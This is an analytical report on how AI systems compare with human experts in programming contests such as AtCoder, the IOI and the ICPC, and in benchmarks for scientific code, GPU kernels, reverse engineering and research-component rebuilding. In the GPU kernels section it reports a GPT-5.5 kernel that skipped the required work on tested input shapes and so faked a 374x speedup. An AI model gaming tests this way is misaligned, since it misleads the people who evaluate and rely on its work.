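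ALE-Agent grew out of ALE-Bench, a collection of 40 problems from past AtCoder heuristic contests that Sakana AI built with AtCoder. Yoichi Iwata, who runs AtCoder's heuristic contests, co-wrote the paper *ALE-Bench* with Imajuku, Horie and colleagues. Several leading models of early 2025 performed at about the level of the median human contestant when Sakana AI had them repeatedly improve their own programs for four hours. ALE-Agent, which had extra instructions about common techniques and generated many candidate programs, reached the top 6.8%. In two live contests in 2025, it came 154th and then 21st, each time against about 1,000 people.

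The December problem was about planning production. Over 500 steps, a player could buy machines that make apples, machines that build those machines, and so on, and had to decide which to upgrade and when. A small change to a plan rarely helps, because switching to a different type of machine improves the result only if many later steps change too. The problem setter expected players to compare a wide range of overall plans first and then use annealing to refine the best ones.

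ALE-Agent found a better method. Its program first built a plan greedily, taking whichever step looked best at the time, and then refined the plan by annealing. Some of the changes it tried during annealing rebuilt large parts of the plan at once, like the swap in the workshop example but on a much larger scale. These changes let the program escape from plans that no small change could improve. The program also gave machines a value before they had started to produce anything, which favored early investment. The human runner-up, yosupo, also made large changes to the plan, but Iwata, quoted by Sakana AI, thought that ALE-Agent's more varied ways of rebuilding it probably made the difference.

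During the four hours, the agent called OpenAI's GPT-5.2 2,654 times and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview 2,119 times, or about 20 calls a minute. The total cost was about $1,300. Sakana AI estimates that a person revises a program at most a dozen times in a contest of this length.

Hiroomi Nochide, one of the world's top players, wrote the problem and had expected it to be too hard for language models, because a good solution seemed to require insight from careful experiments. He did not find that insight in the agent's logs, and still thought humans were better at finding it. The agent had made up for the lack of insight by running a huge number of trials in promising directions.

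One win overstates how good ALE-Agent was. Its rating across all its contests was 2,592, which would have placed it 66th among active players. The lowest-rated human in the 2026 heuristic final was rated 2,904.

### The Calico contest

A human contestant, one of about 2,000, beat the strongest AI agent in Calico, a programming contest at the University of California, Berkeley. The contest included a problem from Frontier-CS, the benchmark that preceded FrontierCS 2.

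The agent still beat more than 99.9% of the field. If the organisers had admitted a random 200 of the 2,000 contestants, there would have been a 90% chance that the winner was left out and the agent came first. "Better than every human in the contest" is therefore a much stronger claim about a large open contest, or a final that selects the world's best players, than about a small group of volunteers.

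### Were the contests fair?

The biggest difference between the two sides is computing power. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that all participants in 2025 worked on identical hardware from AtCoder. That hardware almost certainly did not include the computers that ran OpenAI's model, since the article compares the model to o3, which runs in data centres. Human players also use computers to test their programs, but they have to come up with the ideas themselves, one at a time.

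The rules require each human to work alone, while an AI system can, like a team, pursue many ideas in parallel and then submit the best program. The five-minute wait between submissions does little to reduce this advantage, because contestants can make up their own test data and compare programs without submitting them. A contest between the system and the twelve finalists working together would be informative, as would one that limited the system's budget to one finalist's pay.

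ALE-Agent is the only one of these systems with a known cost. It cost about $325 an hour to run, more than three times the pay of an engineer who earns $100 an hour, and won by getting a better result in the same time. OpenAI's system also won by getting better results in the same time, but without a figure for the computing power it used, nobody outside the company can tell whether it cost more or less than a human expert.

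Extra attempts probably explain more of the lead in the heuristic contests than in the algorithm final. In a heuristic contest, a contestant who can test a thousand variants will usually find a better one than someone who can test ten. More attempts also help with exact problems, but only if at least one attempt contains the right idea. OpenAI's system found the right idea for problems C and E, and none of the humans did.

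Fatigue also favours AI systems. Dębiak had slept about ten hours in the three days before the end of the 2025 final, and described himself as "barely alive". He won anyway, though fatigue may have reduced his margin. In 2026, AtCoder split the heuristic final over two days and took no submissions between 22:00 and 08:00 (AtCoder, *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, 2026). Players could sleep without losing time to submit, but they were still allowed to work through the night. The algorithm finalists competed for only one day, and tiredness is a weak explanation for a margin of 4,000 points.

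OpenAI took part in both years as an exhibition entrant, so its system was not competing for the ordinary prizes. The humans had good reason to try in 2026, because AtCoder offered a 600,000 yen bonus, on top of the 1,000,000 yen first prize, to any human who won a division and also beat the AI. The penalty for wrong answers did not affect the algorithm result, because it only separates contestants with equal scores.

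OpenAI also sponsored the finals in both years. This gave it a commercial interest in an event in which its own product competed, but it had few ways to influence the scores. AtCoder set the problems, and a server ran the programs. In the heuristic division, the final ranking uses test data that no contestant has seen. The organisers also chose a heuristic problem that they thought would suit humans, which worked against the sponsor.

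Companies can choose when to compete, which is a more serious source of bias. OpenAI stayed out of the algorithm division in 2025, when its models were too weak, and entered in 2026, when its tests on past contests suggested that the system would solve every problem. The official results therefore include a win for AI in 2026 but no loss in 2025. Sakana AI, by contrast, entered its agent in contest after contest and published all the results, so readers can compare its best result with its usual performance.

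## The informatics olympiad and the ICPC: what specialised training adds

OpenAI's winning system at the 2026 AtCoder finals ran on a model much like one the company was about to release for general use, so it is unclear whether anyone needs to build a system specially for contests. Two student competitions, the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), offer better evidence, because the chip company NVIDIA trained models specifically for such contests and published the gain from each step, and general-purpose models have attempted the same problems.

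### How the two contests score programs

IOI contestants work alone on six problems over two five-hour days, and each problem is worth up to 100 points. Most of the skill lies in finding a fast enough method, so contestants can earn part of the points by solving easier versions of a problem, called subtasks. A problem about delivery routes might give 20 points for a program that handles ten towns, 30 more if it handles a thousand, and the last 50 if it handles a million. Contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counts. About one contestant in twelve wins gold.

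In the ICPC World Finals, teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. The 2025 final had 12 problems and gave no partial credit. Teams rank by the number of problems they solve. Ties go to the team with the lowest total time, which includes a 20-minute penalty for each wrong submission on a problem the team later solves. The top four teams win gold.

### NVIDIA's contest training

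*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) started from two of NVIDIA's general-purpose Nemotron 3 models. The smaller one has 30 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and uses 3 billion of them for each token. The larger one has 550 billion and uses 55 billion.

The researchers first collected 22,000 problems from two decades of contests and from online programming sites. An automated pipeline packaged each problem with its tests and known solutions, so that software could run and score new programs. They kept a problem only if its tests accepted the correct solutions and rejected the wrong ones. They also removed all problems from IOI 2025 and ICPC 2025, which they wanted to use for evaluation.

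The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked examples. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a general-purpose model from another company, generated 1.2 million solutions, with reasoning, for the small model to train on. Some of these solutions improved on an earlier program. This stage raised the small model's average score on IOI 2025, with one program per problem, from 130 to 280 out of 600 points.

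Reinforcement learning then raised the score to 291. The model wrote 16 programs for each problem, software ran them, and each program received a reward of 1 if it earned full marks and 0 otherwise. Training made the model more likely to write programs like the successful ones. Ficek and colleagues suspect that the gain was small partly because the method compares the 16 programs with each other, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all of them fail or all succeed. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 attempts will fail in about 85% of cases. Reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning raised the original model's score only from 130 to about 149.

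The large model received less training. It made one pass through 477,642 examples and had no reinforcement learning, because that would have cost too much at that size. Its score rose from 273 to 304.

Neither model matched its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on IOI 2025, where the teacher scored about 332 with one program per problem. Both scored higher than the teacher on LiveCodeBench Pro, another collection of contest problems. Much of the apparent specialised skill here is therefore ability that fine-tuning transferred from a stronger general-purpose model to a weaker one.

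### GenCorrect: generating, testing and refining

The remaining gain came from GenCorrect, a procedure that NVIDIA's researchers designed for use during the contest. It changes nothing in the model. For each problem, it repeats four steps:

1. The model writes up to 200 programs, and software checks which of them compile.
2. The software picks ten programs whose text differs as much as possible, sorts the others into groups around them, and chooses the most complete-looking program from each group. It does not yet know which programs work.
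3. It submits those ten and receives their scores on each subtask.
4. The model gets the problem again, along with several earlier programs and the best score so far on each subtask. It chooses a subtask that still has points to win and writes new programs for it.

Five rounds of ten use up the IOI's limit of 50 submissions. In the delivery problem, the first round might produce a program that handles a thousand towns and earns 50 points. The model would then work on the million-town version in the second round.

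| Stage on IOI 2025 | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one program per problem | 130 | 273 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 280 | 304 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 | Not used |
| GenCorrect, first round (10 submissions) | 361 | 344 |
| GenCorrect, fifth round (50 submissions) | 468 | 502 |

Both final scores are above that year's gold threshold of 438.3. Training and GenCorrect contributed about equally for the small model, but for the large model training added 31 points and GenCorrect added 198.

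Generating many programs helps only if a correct one is submitted. If a model solves a subtask 2% of the time, at least one of 200 independent attempts will work 98% of the time, but ten picked at random from those 200 will include a working one only 18% of the time. Choosing ten dissimilar programs helps when most of the 200 share the same wrong idea, but it is still a crude filter. The small model would have averaged 461 points if it could have submitted 200 programs per problem, about 100 more than it earned in GenCorrect's first round. The later rounds, which used feedback from the judge, made up the difference.

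Extra attempts did not make up for the lack of training. With 200 submissions per problem, the original small model averaged 272 points, and its deficit to the trained version grew from 161 points to 189. If training had only made the model's occasional successes more frequent, 200 attempts should have narrowed the gap. The trained model also solved subtasks that the original failed in all 200 attempts.

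GenCorrect helped less on the ICPC problems. The small model went from solving an average of 8.6 problems to 9.4. The large one went from 9.0 to 9.6 and stopped improving after the second round. Ficek and colleagues attribute this to the judge's feedback, since a bare rejection gives the model much less information than a list of subtask scores.

An earlier NVIDIA model, the same size as the small specialist but trained for several fields, not just contests, also reached a gold-medal score on IOI 2025 when allowed enough attempts. With one program per problem, it scored about 223, well below the specialist's 291. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that it scored 439.28, just enough for gold, with up to 2,000 programs per subtask, and 507.66 with up to 5,000. The specialist reached 468 with at most 1,000 programs for a whole problem. In this comparison, contest training mainly reduced the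 computing power needed, though the two models also had different teachers and search procedures.

### The 2026 olympiad

NVIDIA's team ran the large model on the IOI 2026 problems in August, during the official contest and before the problems were public. The model scored 535.4 points. The gold threshold was 361.12, and the best human, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). Ficek and colleagues believe that no AI system had previously outscored the top human on an IOI problem set.

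The team had made several changes for the event, using IOI 2025 for practice. They switched to a better teacher, the general-purpose model GLM-5.2, which raised the large model's one-program score on the practice problems from 304 to 356. They then stored the model's parameters less precisely, which lowered the score by about 40 points but let the model write 3.7 times as fast. For the last round of GenCorrect, the model wrote 1,000 programs per problem instead of 200, as well as code to generate test inputs and a script to score the results. The software ran every program on 100 of these inputs and submitted the ten best-scoring programs. Over the whole contest, the system could write up to 1,800 programs per problem and submit at most 50 of them.

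The system followed the same time and submission limits as the human contestants, including a maximum of one submission a minute, and had no internet access. But the run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it.

Ficek and colleagues say that the result is not an equal-resource comparison with humans. At its peak, the system had 760 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. Using all of them for both five-hour sessions would amount to 7,600 processor-hours, or $38,000 at an assumed rental price of $5 per processor-hour. The true figure could be much lower, because 760 was only the peak.

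Xu told Raxmatullayeva (*From code to reasoning*, 2026) that he and other contestants spent more than two of the five hours each day turning their solutions into code. That left them less than three hours to think about three problems, while the AI system could write 200 programs in parallel.

The lead over Xu was also small enough for luck to matter. After the contest, the team ran the standard version of GenCorrect five times on the same problems. The scores averaged 521.72 but ranged from 495.0 to 545.8, and the lowest would have finished just behind Xu. The live score falls inside that range, so the special last round may have added little or nothing.

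The paper gives no 2026 score for the original large model with GenCorrect, so readers cannot tell how much of the win came from the contest training. It also gives no GenCorrect result for GLM-5.2, the teacher model, which had scored 396 on the practice problems with one program per problem, 40 more than its student.

### General-purpose systems on the same problems

OpenAI has moved away from specialised contest systems. Its mid-ranking entry for IOI 2024, o1-ioi, had extra training on code and a hand-designed selection procedure. For IOI 2025 it trained no custom model and used an ensemble of general-purpose models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* reports that the ensemble ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, with the usual five-hour sessions and 50 submissions per problem. The comparison shows that a year of general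 progress improved results more than the specialised training had, but it doesn't show that specialisation was a handicap, because the models themselves had improved a great deal in that year.

The same approach beat every human team at the ICPC World Finals a month later. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the contest archive CPHOF. The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* reports that the system received the problems in the same format as the students and sent its programs to an official judge. It could run code but had no internet access, an OpenAI researcher confirmed to Willison (2025).

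GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems, all on the first submission, as Ticong (2025) also reports in *OpenAI and Google DeepMind Outshine Students at World's Top Coding Contest*. An experimental OpenAI model solved the twelfth on its ninth submission. The eight wrong submissions would have added 160 minutes of penalty time, but this only breaks ties, and no other team solved all 12. By contrast, NVIDIA's earlier small model needed more than 100 submissions for two of the ten ICPC problems it solved. Submission counts don't show how many programs OpenAI's system wrote and discarded before choosing one to submit.

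Google entered an advanced version of its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model, which solved 10 problems despite starting ten minutes after the students, including Problem C, which no human team solved. According to Google DeepMind (2025), its total time was 677 minutes, which would have put it second. The University of Tokyo also solved 10 problems but had a total time of 1,116 minutes.

There is no 2026 ICPC result yet. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the dates of the 2026 finals as 15 to 20 November, but ICPC now lists them for April 2027.

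General-purpose models have since overtaken NVIDIA's specialist on the IOI. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), a benchmark last updated on 29 October, covers 18 problems from three years of the olympiad, including 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both earned full marks on all 18. For 2026 alone, that gives each of them 600 points, compared with 535.4 for the specialist and 498.27 for Xu. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 95% over the three years. About a year earlier, *LiveOIBench* compared 34 models with human contestants on recent informatics olympiads. GPT-5 was the best of the models but did not match the top medallists.

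The models in Vals AI's test ran in OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent. They could compile and test their own programs but, unlike human contestants, they received no scores from the judge and had to decide for themselves when a program was finished. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 24 minutes and $5.31 per problem, or about $32 for one year's olympiad. Vals AI ran the test after the contest, when solutions were public, but the agents had no internet access. The models' training had also finished before the 2026 problems came out, so they could not have memorised the answers.

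A superhuman result at the IOI therefore no longer requires a model built for contests, or hundreds of parallel attempts and a judge's feedback. Specialised training let NVIDIA achieve one in August with a model that was otherwise well behind the best, and the company plans to release that model.

OpenAI has said that it did not train its general-purpose systems for each particular competition, as The Decoder notes, but their general training may still have included large numbers of contest problems. Such problems suit reinforcement learning because software can score any attempt automatically. The results show that one model can be superhuman at contests and still do other work, but not that contest skill would appear without training on similar problems.

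### Does contest training harm other abilities?

Fine-tuning a model heavily on one kind of example can make it worse at other things. NVIDIA designed the original Nemotron 3 models for agent work, so fine-tuning them for contests could weaken useful abilities. For example, a model trained on hundreds of thousands of self-contained C++ solutions might become more likely to rewrite a file from scratch when a user wants a small repair.

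Ficek and colleagues did not test for this. They evaluated the models only on contest problems and warn that their findings may not apply outside competitive programming. Running the original and contest-trained models on the same repair tasks, such as SWE-bench Verified, would show whether the training had done any damage. Some of the strongest general-purpose models do not seem to face a severe trade-off. GPT-6 Astra, which earned full marks on the olympiad problems, also has an estimated time horizon of about a working week.

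## Specialist tasks outside contests: scientific programs, performance tuning and reverse engineering

Contest problems are useful for training because they have a fully stated goal and software that can score any attempt. Some professional programming tasks share both features, such as making a chemistry simulation match measurements more closely or making a routine run faster. These tasks also require knowledge that contests seldom test, such as how a particular chip moves data. AI systems now beat expert-written code on many of them. However, the human baseline is usually weaker than at AtCoder or the IOI, because researchers have rarely had leading specialists attempt the same tasks under the same limits.

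### One hundred scientific programs

EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test in which agents tried to improve 100 working scientific programs. An agent had up to 12 hours to edit or replace each program and could measure its progress on development data. It won a task if its final program scored higher than an expert solution on held-out test cases. Claude Opus 5.5 won on 86 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol on 81, GLM-5.3 on 67 and Grok 4.7 on 61.

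Each agent had only one run per task, so some results would change in a repeat, but Claude would probably keep its lead over the expert solutions. It beat them by more than five points on 72 tasks, and would still be well ahead if every closer win became a loss. The order of the top two models is much less certain. Even if Claude won every task that GPT-6.1 Sol won, plus five more, chance alone would give all five to the same model one time in 16.

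The expert solutions are human-written references, like the deleted research code in the tests by Mang and colleagues. EconoTimes does not say who wrote them, how long the work took, or whether the experts were trying to maximise the test's score. The 86 wins therefore show that agents can improve on much expert scientific code, but not that they would beat the same experts in a 12-hour contest. EconoTimes also gives no results by field, so Claude's 14 losses could be spread evenly across fields or concentrated in one or two where it is well behind.

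*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test with a lower bar. It gave 16 agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific applications, such as a simulation of air flowing over a wing, and measured the gain over the program they started with. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made every application at least 1.25 times as fast and at least doubled the speed of 23. Some gains required coordinated changes. In one program, a change that gained 1% by itself multiplied the speed by 6.4 once another change was in place. The tasks come from supercomputing competitions, but the researchers scaled them down from clusters of computers to a single machine, so the agents' times can't be fairly compared with the original competitors' times.

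Agents look weaker when a scientific task has fixed requirements to meet instead of a score to raise. *ScienceIDE* (2026) gave them one hour to repair or extend codebases of 10,000 to 100,000 lines, and Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 64.6% of 85 hard tasks. The same model completed 30.0% of the 70 workflows in Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark that draws on scientists' own research. Neither figure has a human result to compare it with, so the low rates don't prove that experts are ahead.

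### Two hours or eight: RE-Bench and Anthropic's hiring test

METR's RE-Bench, an earlier test from 2024, did put human experts under a time limit. It contains seven research-engineering tasks in machine learning, including one to speed up a routine for a graphics processor. According to *RSI-Atlas* (2026), each task has a starting solution and a reference solution that the agent never sees. The reference only sets the scale for scoring, so METR judged who was ahead by comparing the agents with people who had worked on the same tasks.

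In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, every agent outscored the human experts when given two hours, but the experts overtook the best agent when given eight. The experts kept improving with more total time, which METR simulated by taking the best result from several experts. The agents submitted new solutions more than ten times as fast as people did, but most of these barely improved the score. Occasionally one was excellent, and OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each found a solution to the graphics-processor problem that beat the experts' solutions.

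Anthropic has a similar short test, a two-hour take-home exercise for applicants for performance engineering jobs, which involve making code run faster. In November 2025 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.5 had outscored every human candidate to date, using a method that makes several attempts and selects among them. Unlike the people who wrote the scientific programs, the candidates worked under the test's time limit and had a job at stake. But many of the best performance engineers have never applied to Anthropic. The test also lasts only two hours, a time limit at which agents had already led humans on RE-Bench a year earlier, so the result doesn't show who would have been ahead after a week.

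RE-Bench is now too easy to distinguish the strongest models. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which uses METR's logs to count each run as a success or a failure, gives success rates of 1% for o1-preview, 62% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 97% for Claude Opus 4.6. The page doesn't state what score counts as success, so the rates don't show whether the experts would still win at eight hours.

*Singularity-Bench* (2026), which has six harder tasks, compares agents' work with complete systems that people built for developing and running language models. In one task, agents pre-train a model, which is scored on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 12.77, against 14.17 for the human-built baseline. In another task, agents write the software that answers users' requests, which is scored on the money it earns per hour of processor time. Claude's version earned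 $11.52, compared with $8.18 for SGLang, a widely used open-source system. GPT-6.1 Sol's version earned $9.70, but it did so by making users wait longer than many companies would accept. A tenth of its users waited at least 24.3 seconds for the first word, compared with 12 seconds for SGLang and about half a second for Claude's version.

These results again use human references, so they don't repeat RE-Bench's comparison of humans and agents over the same eight hours. But they weaken the idea that agents are good only at quick, shallow improvements. People had already put far more than eight hours into SGLang, and two agents still found a way to earn more from the same hardware.

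### GPU kernels

The most detailed evidence on performance tuning concerns kernels, the short routines that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU). A kernel is narrow, often a single mathematical operation, but a fast one is hard to write. The programmer has to divide the work among thousands of parallel threads and keep them supplied with data, and a design that suits one generation of chip may be slow on the next. Specialists have spent weeks or months on a single kernel.

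*JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an agent does without specialist help. In a prompt of a few lines, the researchers told a general-purpose agent, usually running Claude Fable 5.1, to time an existing kernel and then write one at least 1.2 times as fast without looking at the existing kernel's code. The agent had to build its own tests. The researchers then checked and timed every result themselves and compared it with the fastest version in human-maintained open-source libraries.

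The agent's kernels were faster than the human-maintained library on 8 of 10 operations, by factors of 1.14 to 2.34. They were slower on the other two, both versions of attention, the step in which a language model relates each piece of text to the others. Chen and colleagues also timed kernels from specialised agents, which come with technical notes, search procedures and testing tools for this work. In the table, 1 means the same speed as the library.

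| Operation | General-purpose agent | Best specialised agent |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-4, forward pass | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| FlashAttention-4, backward pass | 1.14 | None released |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention, forward pass | 1.66 | 1.72 |
| Mixture of experts, 8-bit numbers | 1.79 | 1.80 |

For all ten operations, some AI agent has written a kernel faster than the best library version. But for the forward pass of FlashAttention-4, the winning agent had the human experts' source code in its reference material, so it extended their work. The general-purpose agent may also have seen much of the library code during training.

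The comparison also favours the agent because it wrote a separate kernel for each of 42 input shapes (the dimensions of the input, which affect a kernel's speed), while a library has to handle the many shapes its users need. On single shapes, a specialised harness gave no overall gain over the short prompt. It still gave better results when Chen and colleagues asked for code that covered every listed workload of an operation, as many as 100. Outside help therefore became useful again with only a small increase in breadth, since the operation stayed the same.

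Beating expert code is more impressive when that code is good. *KernelShift* (2026) measures the quality of expert code for 79 kernels on Arm processors by comparing each expert version's speed with that of plain code that handles one number at a time. For RMSNorm, the expert version was only 1.3 times as fast as the plain one, and the agents' code was typically six times as fast as the expert version. For two kinds of matrix arithmetic, the expert versions were 25 to 29 times as fast as the plain ones, and the agents' code reached only 57% to 69% of the expert versions' speed.

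Multiplying these figures shows that the ratio to expert code can be misleading. The agents' RMSNorm was about 8 times as fast as plain code, while their matrix code was roughly 14 to 20 times as fast. They still "lost" on the matrix tasks because the experts had sped up that code even more. An agent's measured lead over human code therefore depends heavily on how carefully someone tuned the human code.

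Contest scores can hide the same problem. *Technical Report* (2026), written by a team that entered a 2026 contest for AI-assisted kernels, explains that one track scored each entry by its speedup over a simple reference program. An entry could therefore score well and still be slower than the experts' optimised library. The two baselines are easily confused. *FastKernels* (2026), for example, describes the contest's tasks as scored against expert kernels.

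Some apparent speedups are not real. Chen and colleagues cite a kernel written by GPT-5.5 that should have replaced negative numbers with zero. When the input had a shape used in the tests, the kernel returned the input unchanged, and the benchmark recorded a speedup of 374 times.

Experts also still have design ideas that agents miss. *D2K-Bench* (2026) gave models 26 kernel tasks, with and without an expert's description of how to design the solution. For three strong models, including GPT-6 Astra, the guidance raised the average speedup from 1.69 to 2.49, making the guided kernels about 47% faster than the unguided ones. An agent that beats the library can therefore still fall well short of what an expert and an agent achieve together. Chen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from domain knowledge, probably because they tested general reference material, which a strong model may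 already know, while D2K-Bench supplied a plan for each kernel.

People also influence some results that look fully automatic. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), agents searched for faster kernels on their own, but people decided which ones to submit to a public leaderboard. From late October, they also shifted computing power towards problems where the system was close behind first place.

### Reverse engineering

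Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from its compiled form alone, as when a security analyst examines a virus. Compiling strips out most of the names and comments that explain source code. The work produces an explanation, so software cannot score the result simply by running it, as it can with performance tuning.

*Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared nine AI models with people on two such programs. RPC is a server that uses its own message format and generates a password from the current time. Secrets is an encrypted file manager with a flaw that exposes an administrator's credentials. The models and the people could read the code with analysis tools but could not run it. Each explanation of a program earned up to seven points, one for each fact needed to understand it fully. GPT-5.1 marked the explanations and agreed with human markers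 on 94.5% of a sample of 200 points.

The human results came from an earlier study with 48 participants, ranging from novices to experts. Doria and colleagues ranked them by points per minute on each program and took the ten best as the standard to match. The comparison is therefore with the top fifth of the volunteers, not with the best reverse engineers in the world.

| Average points out of 7 | RPC | Secrets |
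|---|---|---|
| Ten best humans | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Middle 28 humans | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Ten weakest humans | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.2 | 3.2 |

The three strongest models took about 10.5 minutes on RPC and 11.1 on Secrets, averaged over their runs. The ten best humans, selected partly for speed, took 75 and 46.6 minutes, so the models were 7.2 and 4.2 times as fast.

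Doria and colleagues compared the points with a non-inferiority test, which assumes that the agent is worse by at least some margin and rejects that assumption only if the evidence is strong enough. An ordinary statistical test instead looks for a difference between two groups. If it finds none, the groups may be equal, or the samples may be too small to reveal a difference.

The margin here was one point, so the researchers declared an agent non-inferior if they could reject the possibility that its true average was at least one point below the humans', allowing for the spread among its five runs and among the ten humans. On RPC, GPT-5.5 Pro averaged 6.8, which was 0.1 above the humans' 6.7. Based on the published averages and spreads, the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for that difference is about −0.3, well above −1. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 all passed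 on both programs after a correction for the number of tests.

An agent whose true average was 0.9 points below the humans' would still pass, given enough runs, so passing does not show that an agent is as good as they are. The test also cannot show that an agent is better, although all three agents averaged higher than the top humans on Secrets. On RPC, the agents had hardly any room to do better, because the top humans averaged 6.7 out of 7. The agents are clearly faster, and their understanding is at worst slightly lower.

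The larger limitation is that there were only two programs. Running an agent five times on each shows how consistent it is on that program, but not how it would do on others. An agent that could match these experts on only 30% of programs would match them on both of two randomly chosen ones 9% of the time, so two successes out of two are compatible with a success rate well below half. Most of the human participants considered the two programs representative of real software, but both were compact exercises with a definite goal.

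In the study, an agent's score also depended heavily on how it received the code. Gemma 4, a model small enough to run on one GPU, averaged 3.2 points on RPC when it had to request the code piece by piece. When its prompt included a readable reconstruction of the whole program, it averaged 6.8, about the same as the ten best humans.

That method stops working as programs grow. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real programs and found that the reconstructed code of 1.9% to 39.1% of them, depending on the group, exceeded a million-token context window. On larger programs, an agent has to choose what to read and keep track of what it has learned. Human analysts do this by returning repeatedly to the same functions. The strongest agents jumped around the code and rarely reread anything, which worked on programs small enough to fit in the context window.

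## Rebuilding one component of a published research system

Much professional programming means changing one part of a system that other people wrote, whereas a kernel or a small compiled program is self-contained. FrontierCS 2, a benchmark by Mang and colleagues, tests this kind of work. An agent gets a research project's repository (its full set of files) with one component deleted, and has to write a replacement that beats the original.

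Each task is moderate in scope, because the agent may edit only the files that held the missing component. But together the 48 tasks cover 13 fields of computer science, including databases, cryptography, network hardware and robotics. They are spread unevenly, with nine each in databases and machine learning and only one in each of three other fields, so the effective number of fields is about 8.6.

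### Making a task by deletion

To build a task, Mang and colleagues deleted only the code that implements a paper's main contribution and left the code it relies on unchanged. The deleted code is the human reference, and its results on the paper's own workloads are the standard for each measurement. They built every task this way except one, an original code-breaking challenge.

One task comes from SVG-EAR, a method Mang helped develop for speeding up AI video generators. These generators spend most of their time on attention, which relates each piece of a video to the others. SVG-EAR groups similar pieces into clusters. It computes attention exactly for the pairs of clusters where an estimate would be furthest off, and estimates the rest from each cluster's average. The researchers deleted the routines that average the clusters, choose the pairs and compute the attention. Other parts of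 the program still call these routines, so the agent can see what they must take in and return.

To pass, the new code has to run faster than the original code on every test video without noticeably worsening the picture. Three measures of picture quality compare each video with the one full attention would produce.

| Measurement | What it captures | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Latency | Time to generate the video | At most 0.96 times the reference |
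| PSNR | Error in individual pixels | Within 0.25 decibels of the reference |
| SSIM | Differences in local patterns of light and dark | Within 0.01 of the reference |
| LPIPS | Differences in features that a neural network detects | Within 0.005 of the reference |

These tolerances are tight. A 0.25-decibel drop in PSNR means about 6% more squared error. Under the latency rule, an agent also can't pass by writing out the original code from memory, because that would only match the original speed.

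### A five-hour run

The agent has five hours and no internet access. Each time it submits a patch (a set of changes to the code), a separate program called the judge returns a development score and the number of workloads that met each threshold, but not the reference's score. The judge scores at most 100 patches per task, and for seven of the tasks the limit is three. For SVG-EAR, the agent can have 25 patches scored and use 15 hours of GPU time for its own experiments.

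Only the patch that the agent names as final counts towards its result. Mang and colleagues leave this choice to the agent because they consider it part of a researcher's work, so they don't pick its best development patch for it. An agent can therefore write a patch that would have passed and still fail by submitting a different one.

### Results

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks, or 58%. Each of the other 11 agents in the paper passed fewer than half. The public leaderboard has since grown to 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon each passed 26, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 24 and GPT-6 Astra passed 22. No other model passed more than 11.

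If the published code is the human standard, the three best agents are just above the crossover point, but the margin is too small to be sure. An agent with a 50% chance of passing each task would pass at least 28 of them about 16% of the time.

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28 of the 48 tasks. The paper's 11 other agents, with one try each, together passed only four of the 20 tasks it failed, and no agent passed the remaining 16. If Opus's failures had been mostly bad luck, the other agents should have passed many more of those tasks. Some of the tasks seem to be beyond all of these agents. In others, the authors' code may leave so little room for improvement that human experts would fail too.

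Faisal estimates that running Claude Opus 5.5 on all 48 tasks cost about $1,000 in model fees and $400 in computing, or $50 for each component it improved. An engineer paid $100 an hour would have to improve one component every 30 minutes to match that.

### A higher score can still fail

The judge also gives each final patch a combined score from 0 to 100. Most runs that beat the reference's combined score still failed, because they missed a threshold on at least one measurement or workload.

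A task called KV Compaction shows how this can happen. A language model keeps a cache of data about the text it has read, and the agent has to write code that shrinks the cache quickly. The judge then tests whether the model can still answer questions about 24 articles. For each article, the judge multiplies the share of correct answers by a factor that rises with speed. If the caches are equally small, the factor is 0.875 at the reference's speed and about 0.917 at ten times that speed.

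Suppose the reference gets 80% of the answers right on every article, for a score of 70. An agent's code runs ten times as fast and gets 80% right on 22 articles but only 60% on the other two, for a score of about 72. The extra speed outweighs the lower accuracy on those two articles, but anyone who needed them would be worse off. In a real case reported by Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 got the top score on a task with 24 test articles, apparently this one, but failed on two of them.

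The combined score measures average performance, but a task passes only if even its weakest part meets the requirements. Each requirement adds another chance to fail, so the pass rate is bound to look less impressive than the combined score.

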